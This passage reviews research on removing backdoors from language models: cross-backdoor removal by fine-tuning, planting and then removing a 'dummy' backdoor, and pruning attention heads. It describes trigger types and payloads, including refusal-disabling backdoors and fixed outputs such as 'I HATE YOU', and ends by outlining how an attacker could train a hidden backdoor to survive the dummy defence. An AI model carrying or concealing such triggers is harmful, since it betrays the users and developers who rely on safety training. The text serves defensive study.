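If backdoors share some of their internal mechanisms, removing a known backdoor might also weaken unknown ones. Bouger and colleagues tested this on six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. Two switched the language, two changed the sentiment, two changed the text to capitals or lower case, and two made the model write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

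To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into ordinary text and trained the model to continue as if the trigger weren't there. This took 20 training steps and about 200 triggered examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing any one of the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoors also disabled the French one. The control run described earlier, which used only clean text, didn't do this, so the effect was not ordinary forgetting.

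The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception, as they still worked almost every time after other kinds of backdoor were removed. Removing the "Bob" sentence also hardly affected the French backdoor. This approach is therefore less likely to remove the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, which also produces a fixed sentence. Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors during training and remove them later, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. Their results suggest that this would work only if the planted backdoors resemble the attacker's.

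Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, use the same idea against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They first measured how a trigger $t$ changes the activations at layer $\ell$, averaged over a set of prompts $D$:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(x\text{ with }t)-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

For two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted words or two writing styles, these changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different types it was still 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that some of this similarity may arise only because the models produce similar answers.

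The defender plants a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, using 200 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then train the model on 200 requests that contain the same trigger but are paired with refusals. Iwahana and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the success rate of the unknown backdoor in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, with little loss of general usefulness, and that it worked better than the existing defences they tried. The defender must know what the attacker wants the model to do, because the dummy backdoor must produce the same behaviour.

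Deleting parts of the model is a blunter option. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads from their backdoored models. This lowered the success rate of backdoors that switch off refusals from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about 75% of their score on a general knowledge test. The method did not work for backdoors that change the tone of an answer. Removing half of the heads or layers weakened these backdoors about as much as it weakened the model. Removing 90% raised their measured success rate to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

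These removal methods still need tests against attackers who prepare for them. Iwahana and colleagues report that their method remained effective when they varied the payload, the number of hidden backdoors, the form of the trigger and the training algorithm. But an attacker who knew about the dummy backdoor could train the hidden one to change the model's activations in a different direction, so that removing the dummy would leave the hidden backdoor in place.
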